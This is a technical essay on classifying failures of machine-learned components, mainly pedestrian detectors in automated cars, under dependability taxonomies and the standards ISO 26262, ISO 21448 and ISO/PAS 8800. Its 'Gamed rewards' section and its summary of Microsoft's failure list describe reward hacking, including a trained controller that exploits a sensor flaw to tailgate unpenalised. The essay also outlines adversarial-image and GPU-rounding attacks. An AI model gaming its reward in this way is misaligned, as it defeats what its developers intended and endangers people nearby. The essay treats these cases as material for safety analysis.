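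Proponents of this view start with faults and set aside those that only look new. If a neuron in a running network randomly changes its connections, the cause lies in the software that runs the network, and an ordinary program could have the same problem. Other faults are specific to learning. The training set may lack an important group of examples, or the network's topology (the arrangement of its layers and connections) or learning algorithm may be faulty. Developers encounter such faults in practice. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) catalogues them and checks the catalogue with a survey. Thirteen of the 15 types of fault had each been encountered by at least half of the participants, and the rarest by 24%.

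A trained component turns inputs into outputs, and a bad training set changes which inputs get a wrong output. According to Salay and colleagues, such a fault can only raise the error rate, so the only possible failure is "an incorrect output for some input". Most failures of hand-written software take the same form. A program with a mistyped constant, for example, gives wrong answers to some inputs and right answers to the rest. Salay and colleagues conclude that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of a programmed one, and that the standard's existing recommendations apply to it. They do want to change the search for faults, which needs tools made for learning, such as one that traces misclassifications back to bad training data.

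The argument is slightly incomplete because networks also crash and produce late outputs, but those failures belong to other existing classes, so the omission doesn't weaken the conclusion. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on networks for highly automated driving, gives examples of what can go wrong: false positives (reports of things that aren't there), false negatives (misses), wrong sizes or locations, unreliable confidence estimates and computation that takes too long. The last is a performance failure and the others are value failures.

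The claim is also limited in scope, since Salay and colleagues think that ISO 26262 fits learned components only in part. About 40% of its techniques for individual software units, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, do not apply to a trained network at all. They also describe a hazard that involves no malfunction, in which a driver stops monitoring the steering because the assistance seems smarter than it is. The standard's definition of a hazard excludes this case, and they recommend widening the definition. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly keeps the definitions of fault, error and failure by Laprie, who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, but calls for new norms for systems that use machine learning.

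### Failing while meeting the specification

The 2004 taxonomy defines failure relative to a system's function, so a detector can fail even if nothing in it is broken and it does what its training made it do. When a component fails while meeting its specification, Avižienis and colleagues locate the fault in the specification. The specification may omit something, include something wrong, such as an unwarranted assumption, or describe the operating environment incompletely.

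Suppose the brief for the detector's training images asked for pedestrians by day and by night but did not mention bicycles. The people who collected the images followed the brief, and the training software worked. Missing the person with the bicycle is still a failure of the detector, because its function is to find people.

The taxonomy also has room for additions. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight criteria, which would give 256 combinations if all were possible. They identified 31 likely combinations and expected that others might turn up. But in 2004 they objected to the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for threats that already had names.

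The existing classes are broad enough to cover perhaps any phenomenon, so fitting a phenomenon into one of them doesn't show that they are enough. The class should also help an engineer guard against the phenomenon.

### Four candidates for something new

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, sometimes too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misreads it. Computer security already has a counterpart. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. Their example is a script that exploits an unchecked memory buffer. Running the script is a malicious external fault, while the unchecked buffer is usually an honest mistake made during development. An adversarial image corresponds to the script, and the network's sensitivity to it corresponds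 to the buffer. Engineers can therefore make it harder for attackers to tamper with images, or reduce the network's sensitivity, for example by including altered images in its training.

A more recent attack can change how a network classifies an input without altering the input. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) describes how an outside program can exploit this by running matrix multiplications of a well-chosen size on the same chip. The experiments used graph neural networks, which work on data about connected items, so they do not show that a pedestrian detector is equally vulnerable. The attack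 has a precedent in the 2004 taxonomy, where someone heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past the software's security.

**Inputs unlike the training data.** The lack of bicycles in the training set is a dormant development fault. Avižienis and colleagues call the input that activates such a fault the activation pattern, and they call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation. The bicycle gap is solid because the same frame will normally activate it every time, so neither retrying nor running identical copies protects against it.

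The location of the fault is less clear when the world changes after the detector is finished. Suppose electric scooters become common three years after training and the detector misses one. The miss is a value failure, but the fault could be that the description of the operating environment was incomplete, or that the manufacturer didn't update the detector, since Avižienis and colleagues count modifications during use as maintenance. The definitions don't settle which explanation is right, and different people would probably be responsible in each case.

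Networks usually attach a confidence score to each detection, but a network can make a confident error, which is a wrong answer with a high score. If the scores are reliable, about 800 of every 1,000 detections with a score of 0.8 are correct, so the scores are too high if only 600 are. A brake controller that treats low scores as a warning gets no warning of a confident error, so this is an unsignalled failure. Unusually, the answer and the warning come from the same network, so they may share a fault. Kopetz raised much the same objection to error detectors on the same chip as the component they check. The problem is worse for a missed pedestrian, because someone the network does not detect has no score at all.

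**Gamed rewards.** In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible under a reward function written by its developers. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that loses reward for driving too close to other cars. Training may produce a controller that exploits a weakness of the sensors so that the penalty never applies. For instance, the car could follow another at 6 metres and lose no reward because its sensors report 15. This is a specification fault, because the developers wrote a penalty for a small measured distance when they intended to penalise a small real one. Salay and colleagues accept that such hazards may be unique to machine learning, but the hazards still fit within the standard's existing guidelines because engineers can trace them to faults.

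That tracing is easy once somebody has noticed the tailgating. Finding the mistake in the reward function beforehand is much harder, and having a name for it doesn't help much. The same is true of many older faults. Avižienis and colleagues note that people often recognise a developer's bad decision as a fault only after the system has misbehaved.

### The chain inside a trained detector

The detailed application of the old chain to a trained model is the work of Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. He starts from the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues and gives some of the links new names. In the braking car, his terms line up with theirs roughly as follows:

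| Burton's term | Nearest term in the 2004 taxonomy | In the braking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Fault in the development process | The training set has few people pushing bicycles at night |
| Insufficiency | Dormant fault in the component | The network does not generalise to such people |
| Triggering condition | Activation pattern | One of them steps into the road |
| Erroneous model output | Failure of the detector, error within the car | The list omits her |
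| Safety-related failure | Failure of the larger system | Later checks do not compensate, and the car acts unsafely |

Burton and the 2020 strategy paper both call the bad list an error and reserve "failure" for a later stage. Under the 2004 definitions, the list is a failure if the system being considered is the detector, and an error if it is the whole car.

To say what counts as a failure without specifying the right answer for every image, Burton uses a contract:

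for every input *i*: A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here A is a set of assumptions about the input, M(*i*) is the output of the whole learning system, including its checks, and G is a set of guarantees that the output must meet whenever the assumptions hold. For pedestrian recognition, Burton's guarantee is that the system correctly detects each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of *N* images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. If a designer sets *N* to 3, the system may miss a pedestrian in two consecutive frames, but a third miss is a failure. By then the braking car has travelled about two metres. Nobody can prove that such a contract holds for all possible inputs, so he looks for evidence that it holds often enough.

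The chain also shows where each protection acts. A better training set removes a cause, and a test for unfamiliar inputs detects a triggering condition. A comparison with radar can reveal an incorrect list before the car acts on it. Driving more slowly in bad weather reduces the number of errors and the harm they do.

Burton supports only part of the view. He keeps the chain but limits functional safety to faults in the hardware and software that run the model. He covers the model's own insufficiencies under a different standard, ISO 21448, because he thinks the usual software methods are poorly suited to finding them.

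Other engineers have fitted learned components into existing forms of analysis. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of basic events. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) builds one for a malfunctioning alert that depends on a trained model detecting a sign. The model's malfunction, either a false detection or a missed one, is a basic event in the same tree as random hardware failures. The only special treatment is a note that this event represents insufficient performance, not broken hardware. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the chain from fault to error to failure to language models that use software tools for long tasks. A badly formed request to a tool can be an error from which the agent recovers, while disclosing information without authorisation is a failure whatever the final answer is.

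### Which error-detection mechanisms carry over

If the failures are the same, the existing ways of detecting them should still work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement to see how far this holds. The standard lists six mechanisms for detecting errors at the software architecture level. The examples here are for the braking car.

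| Mechanism | Salay and Czarnecki's judgement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range checks on inputs and outputs | Unaffected by machine learning | Reject a distance of minus three metres |
| Control flow monitoring | Unaffected by machine learning | Check that the program's steps run in the right order |
| Plausibility checks | Limited to what a partial specification covers | Reject a pedestrian three metres tall |
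| Detection of data errors | Limited to what a partial specification covers | Reject a frame that violates a stated condition on images |
| External monitoring | Limited to what a partial specification covers | Have a separate program check each list against known rules |
| Diverse software design | Applicable | Compare networks of different types or with different training sets |

Only range checks and control flow monitoring carry over unchanged, and neither would detect that a person is missing from a list. Diverse design might, if the second network detects the person the first one missed. Salay and Czarnecki consider all four mechanisms for handling a detected error applicable, although parallel redundancy again depends on the versions being different.

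### If nobody can specify a pedestrian

Three of the six mechanisms depend on a partial specification because a complete one may not exist. In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues concede, following an earlier argument by Spanfelner and colleagues, that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, and no list of rules captures them fully. This seems to be a problem for the view that the failure is an incorrect output, because it is unclear what makes an output incorrect if nobody can write down the correct one.

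The concession matters less for classifying failures than it seems to. An investigator who looks at the recorded frame can see a person pushing a bicycle and knows she should have been on the list. As Salay and Czarnecki remark, everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. Some cases will be doubtful, such as a figure almost entirely hidden by a van, but the 2004 definitions allow for disputed failures.

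Machine learning makes a component harder to check in advance. Salay and Czarnecki scored how many of the standard's recommended methods remain usable under different conditions, giving more weight to the more strongly recommended ones. When there is no specification but the model is interpretable, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. When there is a specification but the model is uninterpretable, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. A neural network that detects pedestrians has no specification and is also uninterpretable.

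Salay and Czarnecki propose specifying as much as possible. Part of the specification can be necessary conditions, which every pedestrian meets, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, or 9 feet in the 2017 paper. A monitor can use these to reject some false positives, but not to detect a missed person. For that it needs a sufficient condition, which only pedestrians meet. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. Anything that meets this condition should have been detected as a pedestrian. But a person in a wheelchair doesn't meet it, and to apply it the monitor has to recognise legs and arms in an image, which are no easier to specify than pedestrians. Partial specifications are therefore weakest against misses, which are the more dangerous error for the braking car.

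Another kind of rule lets a monitor detect some errors without a definition of a pedestrian. Moving the contents of an image one pixel to the right should not change whether it contains a pedestrian, so if the detector finds a pedestrian in only one version, one of its answers is wrong. This check does not catch a detector that misses the pedestrian in both versions.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose replacing the requirement with a stricter one that engineers can specify. The car could detect all obstacles within 10 metres, rather than all pedestrians, using lidar or radar and conventional signal processing. That would include the person with the bicycle. The braking car would need a longer range, since it takes about 13 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour at 7.5 metres per second squared. It would also brake for harmless objects such as a cardboard box. The substitution fails if the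 car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person.

### Whether "value failure" is too broad

A class can be correct and still be of little use to a designer, because it can cover failures that need different remedies. Suppose one detector misses each pedestrian in a random 1% of frames, and another misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every frame. Both have value failures, meaning an incorrect output for some input, and both miss people at the same average rate. If the first detector's misses are independent, the probability that it misses a given person for ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. For the second, the probability is one in a hundred. Remembering detections for a few frames nearly solves the first detector's problem but doesn't help the second.

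Defenders of the existing classes can reply that a broad class should be subdivided, and engineers already have several ways to do this. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) divides perception errors by their effect on safety. Some errors make a dangerous scene look safe, such as missing an object or detecting a pedestrian at 30 metres who is really at 12. Others make a safe scene look dangerous. *The missing link* (2021) defines misperception patterns, such as FN₂₀, which covers every frame with a false negative within 20 metres of the car. Patterns can also describe whole drives, so a designer could define one for ten successive FN₂₀ frames, which would distinguish the two detectors above.

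Burton's analysis of pedestrian detection matches subclasses of failure to causes and protections. He lists adversarial training against false negatives caused by oversensitivity to small changes in the image, and a run-time test for unfamiliar data against false positives caused by a shift in the inputs. This is an ordinary FMEA with finer entries. Companies have also adopted the method, as in Torc's *Introducing The ML FMEA*.

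Someone still has to identify the failure modes to list. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) assumes that the designer knows the possible failure modes of each module and output, and defends this assumption by noting that the designer can always add an "unknown failure mode" to the list. Adding that entry makes the list complete but gives the designer no guidance on what to build for it.

Subdividing the old classes also loses some of their usefulness. A heartbeat detects a crash whether the component is a detector, a route planner or a database, so designers have a standard protection to start from. A class such as false negatives within 20 metres applies to only one task, and engineers have to look for a protection, which they may not find, and test how well it works. Burton's table has no run-time measure for incorrect classifications, and he warns that some false negatives may have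 no effective one either, in which case the protection has to come from the training data and the design of the network.

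## The view that learned components need a new class

Engineers who want a new class of failure for learned components start with the example of a detector that misses a pedestrian even though every part works as built. They argue that an engineer can complete a conventional failure analysis of such a detector without finding the danger.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, contrast ISO 26262, which focuses on malfunctions, with ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise because the intended function is not good enough, as when an object detector mistakes one object for another. The British Standards Institution's *Driving safety forward* calls the subject of ISO 21448 "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults".

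*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a video of a Tesla turning right at a T-junction. The software detected and tracked a pedestrian but did not predict that the pedestrian would cross, so the car did not slow down and the driver took over. According to the paper, the car had no fault in the sense of ISO 26262. Error-correcting memory and watchdogs would not have reacted.

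Salay and colleagues would probably answer that the fault was in the training or the design. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define "fault". Every detector misses some people, however well it is trained. If each miss proves a fault, no detector is free of faults, and engineers cannot use freedom from faults as a goal. Under ISO 21448, engineers instead accept that a sound component has limits and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

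### How ISO 21448 describes a hazard

ISO published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022, after a provisional version in January 2019. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or capability. A specification is insufficient if, for example, it sets the car's following distance without considering wet roads. Capability is insufficient if the camera and network can't do what the specification requires, such as recognising a person in dark clothing at 60 metres. The standard calls this second kind a "performance insufficiency", where "performance" means what the component can do, not how quickly it responds.

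An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Fu and colleagues list unusual road users, weather, glare and electromagnetic interference as examples. The component then produces an output insufficiency, such as a list with a person missing, and this may make the whole car behave hazardously:

functional insufficiency + triggering condition → output insufficiency → hazardous behaviour → possible harm

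The chain can end before anyone is in danger. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that encounters an unfamiliar road sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network misclassifies it as another sign that also requires stopping, its output is wrong but the car still stops.

Nothing in this chain is specific to learning. Fu and colleagues count shortcomings of sensors, actuators and probabilistic calculations as functional insufficiencies, along with those of neural networks. If low sun can blind a camera, that is a functional insufficiency whether a neural network or a hand-written program processes the images. ISO 21448 therefore provides a class that includes the typical failures of learned components, but other components need that class too.

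### A pedestrian missed in the rain

Suppose the car with automatic braking approaches a woman crossing the road in heavy rain. The detector leaves her off its list, and the car does not brake. Two investigators could explain the failure differently.

In one case, the investigators find that water has leaked through a cracked seal into the camera's electronics and corrupted part of the image. In the other, the camera, cable and computer pass every test, the weights have not changed since training, and a new car of the same model also fails to detect her. The network does not reliably recognise people through heavy rain.

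| Step | Cracked seal, under ISO 26262 | Sound car, under ISO 21448 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcoming | Fault: the seal is cracked | Functional insufficiency: the network is unreliable in heavy rain |
| What happens next | Error: water corrupts the image | Triggering condition: heavy rain falls at the crossing |
| Output of the detector | Failure: the list omits her | Output insufficiency: the list omits her |
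| Behaviour of the car | Malfunction: it does not brake | Hazardous behaviour: it does not brake |

The brake controller receives the same list in both cases, on time and without a warning. Both cases are unsignalled value failures in the older terminology. So "output insufficiency" is a new name for an existing category of failure, while "functional insufficiency" refers to a kind of cause.

The repair depends on the cause, however. A better seal, or a second camera of the same type with an intact seal, would solve the first problem. Neither would help in the second case, because a second camera would pass an equally rainy image to the same network. Fu and colleagues mention several measures against insufficiencies, including combining sensors and giving radar more weight in rain and the camera more weight in clear weather. Engineers can also restrict the operational design domain, meaning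 the conditions in which the system may drive.

A rough calculation suggests that such a restriction can make dangerous misses much rarer. Suppose a self-driving version of the car meets a pedestrian in heavy rain once in 50 hours of driving, and misses one in 1,000 of these pedestrians for long enough to be dangerous. That gives one dangerous miss in 50,000 hours. If the car does not drive itself when its rain sensor detects heavy rain, and the sensor detects 98% of such rain, the rate falls to one in 2.5 million hours. This assumes that misses are equally likely in the heavy rain the sensor fails to detect. The safety of the restricted car depends on the rain sensor, and Fu and colleagues list wrong weather classification as an output insufficiency in its own right.

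### The four areas of scenarios

An engineer looking for faults can work from a list of parts, but no such list exists for triggering conditions. ISO 21448 therefore sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The car has braked for pedestrians in every test in light rain | Tests in heavy rain have produced missed pedestrians |
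| Unknown | The car would brake for a person under a transparent umbrella, but nobody has tried it | The car would miss a person whose umbrella reflects a shop sign, but nobody has tried it |

Developers try to shrink the two unsafe areas. When a tester discovers the problem with the reflecting umbrella, that scenario moves from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe. Once engineers have corrected the problem, it moves to known and safe. Developers cannot show that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain, so they have to argue that the car will meet them rarely enough. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from ASAM, an association that standardises vehicle testing, describes the required proof as showing that the car behaves safely in the known scenarios and that further unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely.

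Abrecht and colleagues point out that the standard also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use, partly to find risks that appear as the world changes. Manufacturers must therefore watch for changes such as electric scooters becoming common after training, whether or not engineers have decided where the fault lies.

These duties are probably the supporters' best argument for a new class. A manufacturer that has shown its hardware to be reliable and its code to be correct must still search for scenarios in which the car is unsafe, and keep searching after the sale. Classifying the missed pedestrian as a value failure would not by itself require anyone to do this.

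### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The division into two standards is awkward for a trained network, since a damaged weight and a gap in the training data can produce the same wrong output. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in production vehicles. An engineer can therefore address a flipped bit and the network's poor performance in rain in the same safety argument.

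The document describes properties that developers can use to argue that an AI system is safe enough. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO, not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It does not explain, for example, how to test a pedestrian detector in rain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years. The deadline for ISO/PAS 8800 is December 2030. In February 2026 ISO marked it for revision (status code 90.92). BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the British edition of ISO 21448, is also under review.

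### Why test drivers took over

A separate class for insufficiencies would matter less if most dangerous failures came from broken parts. The evidence usually cited on this comes from California, where companies testing automated cars must report disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the test driver.

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed companies' reports covering September 2014 to November 2016. During that period, 144 cars drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode, and the companies reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The researchers converted the scanned reports to text and built a dictionary of phrases that indicated particular causes. A program then assigned each disengagement the cause whose phrases best matched its report. For example, it attributed "Software module froze" to the computing system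 and "didn't see the lead vehicle" to machine learning.

They attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning, made up of about 44% for perception and 20% for planning and control. About a third went to hardware and software problems in the computing system. The proportions differed greatly between companies:

| Company | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | Computing system | Unknown |
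| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | 572 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0% |
| Nissan | 135 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| Waymo | 464 | 53% | 10% | 36% | 0% |

Banerjee and colleagues publish this breakdown only for these four companies and for Tesla, which they excluded and whose disengagements nearly all had unknown causes. Applying the four companies' percentages to their disengagements attributes 921 of 1,431, or 64%, to machine learning. The headline figure therefore seems to rest on about 27% of all the disengagements. Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise reported nearly all the others. Excluding Volkswagen would raise the 64% to 78%.

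"Machine learning" is a broad label here too. Banerjee and colleagues assign undetected pedestrians, construction zones, rain and sun glare to the perception category. But the companies had not disclosed how their cars worked, so when a car was reported to have failed to detect something, the cause could have been a trained network, a dirty lens or a hand-written filter. The category resembles functional insufficiency more than failure of a learned component.

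Fu and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NXP, used that distinction to classify more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. They found that insufficiencies had caused about five times as many as system faults. They counted a fault only where the report clearly stated one, which may inflate the ratio. If a software bug delayed the sensor data and the car then planned a bad turn, the company might report only the bad turn.

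The two studies agree that limits of perception and planning led to more disengagements than acknowledged hardware and software faults did. The ratio was two to one in the first study and five to one in the second, but the companies, definitions and sorting methods all changed between them, so the ratios do not show a trend.

Self-reported disengagements also have more basic limits. Each company decides what counts as a failure of its technology, which allows underreporting, and Banerjee and colleagues could not estimate how much occurred. Some companies test in harder conditions than others. Companies also choose how to describe an event. In one accident, a Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop, the test driver took over, and a car behind hit the prototype. Banerjee and colleagues say that the company's log attributed such events either to a recklessly behaving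 road user or to incorrect prediction of behaviour.

More importantly, these reports count interventions rather than wrong outputs. If the detector misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nobody intervenes or files a report. A nervous driver may also take over when the software was about to brake correctly. The car started 48% of the disengagements in the earlier data, so its software had detected some problem, but the published figures do not show how many of these concerned perception. A car without a test driver cannot produce a disengagement of this kind.

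### What the videos show

Because the reports were often vague, Fu and colleagues also watched 32 videos of road tests, totalling 10 hours and 17 minutes and covering nine brands of system. Many of the cars had a screen showing the objects the software had detected and the path it planned, which the researchers compared with the street. If the screen didn't show a traffic light that was at the junction, for example, they recorded an output insufficiency.

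They found 71 driving scenarios with output insufficiencies, about one for every nine minutes of video. They judged that 62, or 87%, could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. Neither figure can be taken as a rate for ordinary driving, because some of the videos came from the developers, who may have chosen favourable ones, and independent drivers may have preferred to publish eventful trips.

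From this material Fu and colleagues derived 16 types of output insufficiency in four categories:

| Category | Number of types | Examples | Standard of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 8 | Missed object, object that isn't there, wrong location of the car | What is really there |
| Traffic rules | 2 | Misread traffic light, failure to give way | The rules |
| Motion plan | 3 | Unsafe path, indecision, a manoeuvre that confuses others | Human intuition |
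| Operational design domain | 3 | Wrong classification of weather, road or traffic | What is really there |

These types describe what the software got wrong but not why. Fu and colleagues chose them because causes are very diverse and an outside observer cannot see them. They argue for treating insufficiencies separately, but defenders of the existing classes could adopt their classification unchanged, because it classifies outputs and nearly every entry is a form of value failure.

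The standard of comparison is the more useful addition for a designer. A program can compare the car's speed with the limit during the drive, but it has no independent record of which pedestrians are present. Even with a complete recording, an investigator must rely on human judgement to decide whether a manoeuvre was confusing.

Fu and colleagues' simulations also showed, incidentally, that insufficiencies overlap with the old classes. When the graphics chip was overloaded, it could drop a video frame, and the software then missed objects. They count the limited hardware as a possible triggering condition. In the older scheme, the missing frame is an omission failure, which designers already guard against with frame numbers and deadline checks. An engineer who recorded only "insufficiency: missed object" might start collecting new training images even though the system needed a faster chip.

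### "Formally correct" but unsafe

Other authors have proposed lists of failure modes specific to machine learning. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) for software developers, lawyers and policymakers. It separates 11 attacks from six unintended failures, and defines an unintended failure as "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

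The definition fits some of their examples. In one, a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. The robot did what its reward function specified, but the developers forgot to include the vase in that function. But the list also includes networks that misclassify images because of fog or noise, and a wrong label is not formally correct by any test that compares it with the right one. The network is correct only in the sense that it carried out its arithmetic correctly, which is also true of any program with a design mistake.

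The six entries also belong to different stages of the chain:

| Entry | What it names |
| --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | A flaw in the stated goal, and the behaviour that exploits it |
| Side effects | Harm done while pursuing the goal |
| Distributional shift | A difference between the training or test environment and the real one |
| Natural adversarial examples | Unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong |
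| Common corruptions | Inputs degraded by fog, noise, tilting and the like |
| Incomplete testing | An omission by the developers |

Only side effects and the behaviour half of reward hacking are failures observable at the output. The woman missed in the rain could come under distributional shift, common corruptions and incomplete testing all at once. A designer could use the list as a reminder to run certain tests, such as trying a trained controller in a slightly changed environment. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, learned agents avoided lava in a simulated world throughout training but failed to avoid it after the researchers moved it slightly.

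They prescribe no technical protections, because the right ones depend on the situation. They report that Microsoft changed its company-wide development process, giving engineers a guide to threats against machine learning and security staff a standard way to classify weaknesses. Those changes deal more with attacks than with mistakes a detector makes without being attacked.

### Safety concerns about deep learning

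Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch say explicitly that their list consists of causes. They define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network. Some of the same researchers listed nine concerns in 2020, and the list grew to 14 after discussions with engineers. Three of the 14 come from the open world in which cars drive, four from the data, four from the nature of the networks and three from how developers evaluate them.

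They argue that classifying outputs is not enough, because different conditions can produce the same wrong output and require different remedies. The woman in the rain is an example. The concerns below are theirs, and the explanations show how each could apply to her.

| Safety concern | Possible explanation of the miss | What an engineer would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insufficient coverage of the open world | Few training images show people in heavy rain | Collect more of them |
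| Insufficient labelling quality | Annotators left blurred figures unmarked | Correct the labels |
| Domain mismatch | The training images came from a camera that stays drier | Record images with the production camera |
| Brittleness | Small changes between frames make the network lose her | Train on slightly altered images, or remember detections between frames |
| Evaluation that ignores safety | Good average accuracy hid poor results in rain | Report results in rain separately |

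Collecting more images would help little if annotators kept leaving blurred figures unmarked. The list of concerns therefore helps an engineer choose between remedies, which the term "value failure" does not. It is most useful during development, when the engineer can inspect the data and retrain the network. At run time, the brake controller has only the list of pedestrians, which cannot be used to determine which concern caused a person to be missing.

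The last row of the table, poor evaluation, differs from the others in that it kept the developers from finding out that the network would miss people, but did not cause it to miss them. The same is true of incomprehensibility, the concern that nobody can follow how a network reaches its answer. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the concerns partly overlap, and see no harm in this because one remedy can address several at once. But the overlap makes it hard to count how often each concern causes a failure, which an engineer would want to know before deciding which to work on first.

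Other researchers have divided the subject differently. Abrecht and colleagues describe one list of five insufficiencies, including lack of robustness and lack of efficiency, and another of four, including instability and incorrect internal logic. They treat slow computation as a property to evaluate, because a late answer can have the same effect as a wrong one, but dependable computing already classes late answers as timing failures. Researchers are far from agreeing on the number and boundaries of the proposed categories, whereas engineers have used crash, omission, timing and value failures for decades with only small differences in wording.

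### When the model no longer fits the machine

Bulusu's *SoK* (2025), a review of research on cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machines), classifies each disturbance by its origin, the layer of the system where it appears, and its effect. For effects, it keeps two of the old categories, corrupted values and disturbed timing, and adds a third, "model mismatch", in which the controller's assumptions about the machine no longer match the machine.

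His main example is a drone that picks up a load. The load changes how the drone responds, but the control program still uses settings chosen for the unloaded drone. A simplified version of his equations shows what can happen. Let *x* be the drone's tilt away from level, *u* the correction, and *k* the time step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₖ + *u*ₖ, with *u*ₖ = −*K* *x*ₖ

The number *a* is the factor by which the tilt would change at each step without correction, and *K* is the strength of the correction. The tilt therefore follows *x*ₖ₊₁ = (*a* − *K*) *x*ₖ, and it shrinks toward zero only if *a* − *K* lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the designers measured *a* = 1.2 and chose *K* = 0.5. A tilt of one degree then shrinks to 0.7 degrees after one step and to about 0.03 after ten. If the load raises *a* to 1.6, *a* − *K* becomes 1.1, and the same tilt grows to about 2.6 degrees after ten steps.

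In this example the sensor reports the right tilt, the program computes what its designers intended, and every command arrives on time. A range check raises no alarm until the tilt is large. But the controller's function is to keep the drone level, and judged by that function, its commands have the wrong values because of the mismatch. The old classes therefore still cover this failure, although it comes closer than any other proposal to one they miss. The mismatch also overlaps with Bulusu's own origin category, which includes "control-semantic" faults that arise when the program's interpretation of the machine diverges from reality.

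A designer who uses the term will still look for different remedies. A controller that estimates the effect of the load and adjusts *K* would help the drone. In the example, raising *K* to 0.9 would bring the factor back to 0.7. A program that compares the predicted tilt with the measured tilt and reports a growing difference would also help. Checking the sensors more carefully would not help.

Bulusu states that mismatches of this type account for a large share of real failures, but gives no count. He also finds that most research has focused on attacks that falsify sensor values, and that few researchers treat a drifting model as a main cause of failure. The drone's controller is hand-written, so model mismatch, like functional insufficiency, is not limited to learned components. A trained detector can also become mismatched when the world changes after training, but the drone's remedy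 is hard to apply to it. The drone can predict its tilt and measure it a moment later, whereas the car has no comparable measurement of how many pedestrians should be on its list.

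## The view that any failure should be assumed and the component's authority limited

Supporters of the existing classes and of a new one both try to establish how a learned component can fail, but other engineers think a safe design doesn't require that knowledge. They assume that the component may do anything at all (an arbitrary failure in the old terminology) and build the rest of the system to stay safe anyway. The safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, then rests on the parts around the learned component. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) take this position openly in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treating neural networks as inherently untrustworthy and leaving their verification to others.

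Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the term "run-time assurance" for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and change the unsafe ones. Such a mechanism does not become harder to verify as the controller becomes more complex, and developers can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mechanism should not be a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

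### Using a component that nobody can verify

The best-known design of this type is Lui Sha's Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's 2001 article on it as presenting a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a recovery block that sorts lists. The primary is a fast program that engineers cannot verify, and the alternate is a slow one they have verified. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and the slow one takes over if a check finds the result out of order or a timer runs out. Engineers do not need to know how the fast program might fail, because the timer catches crashes and delays and the check catches wrong results.

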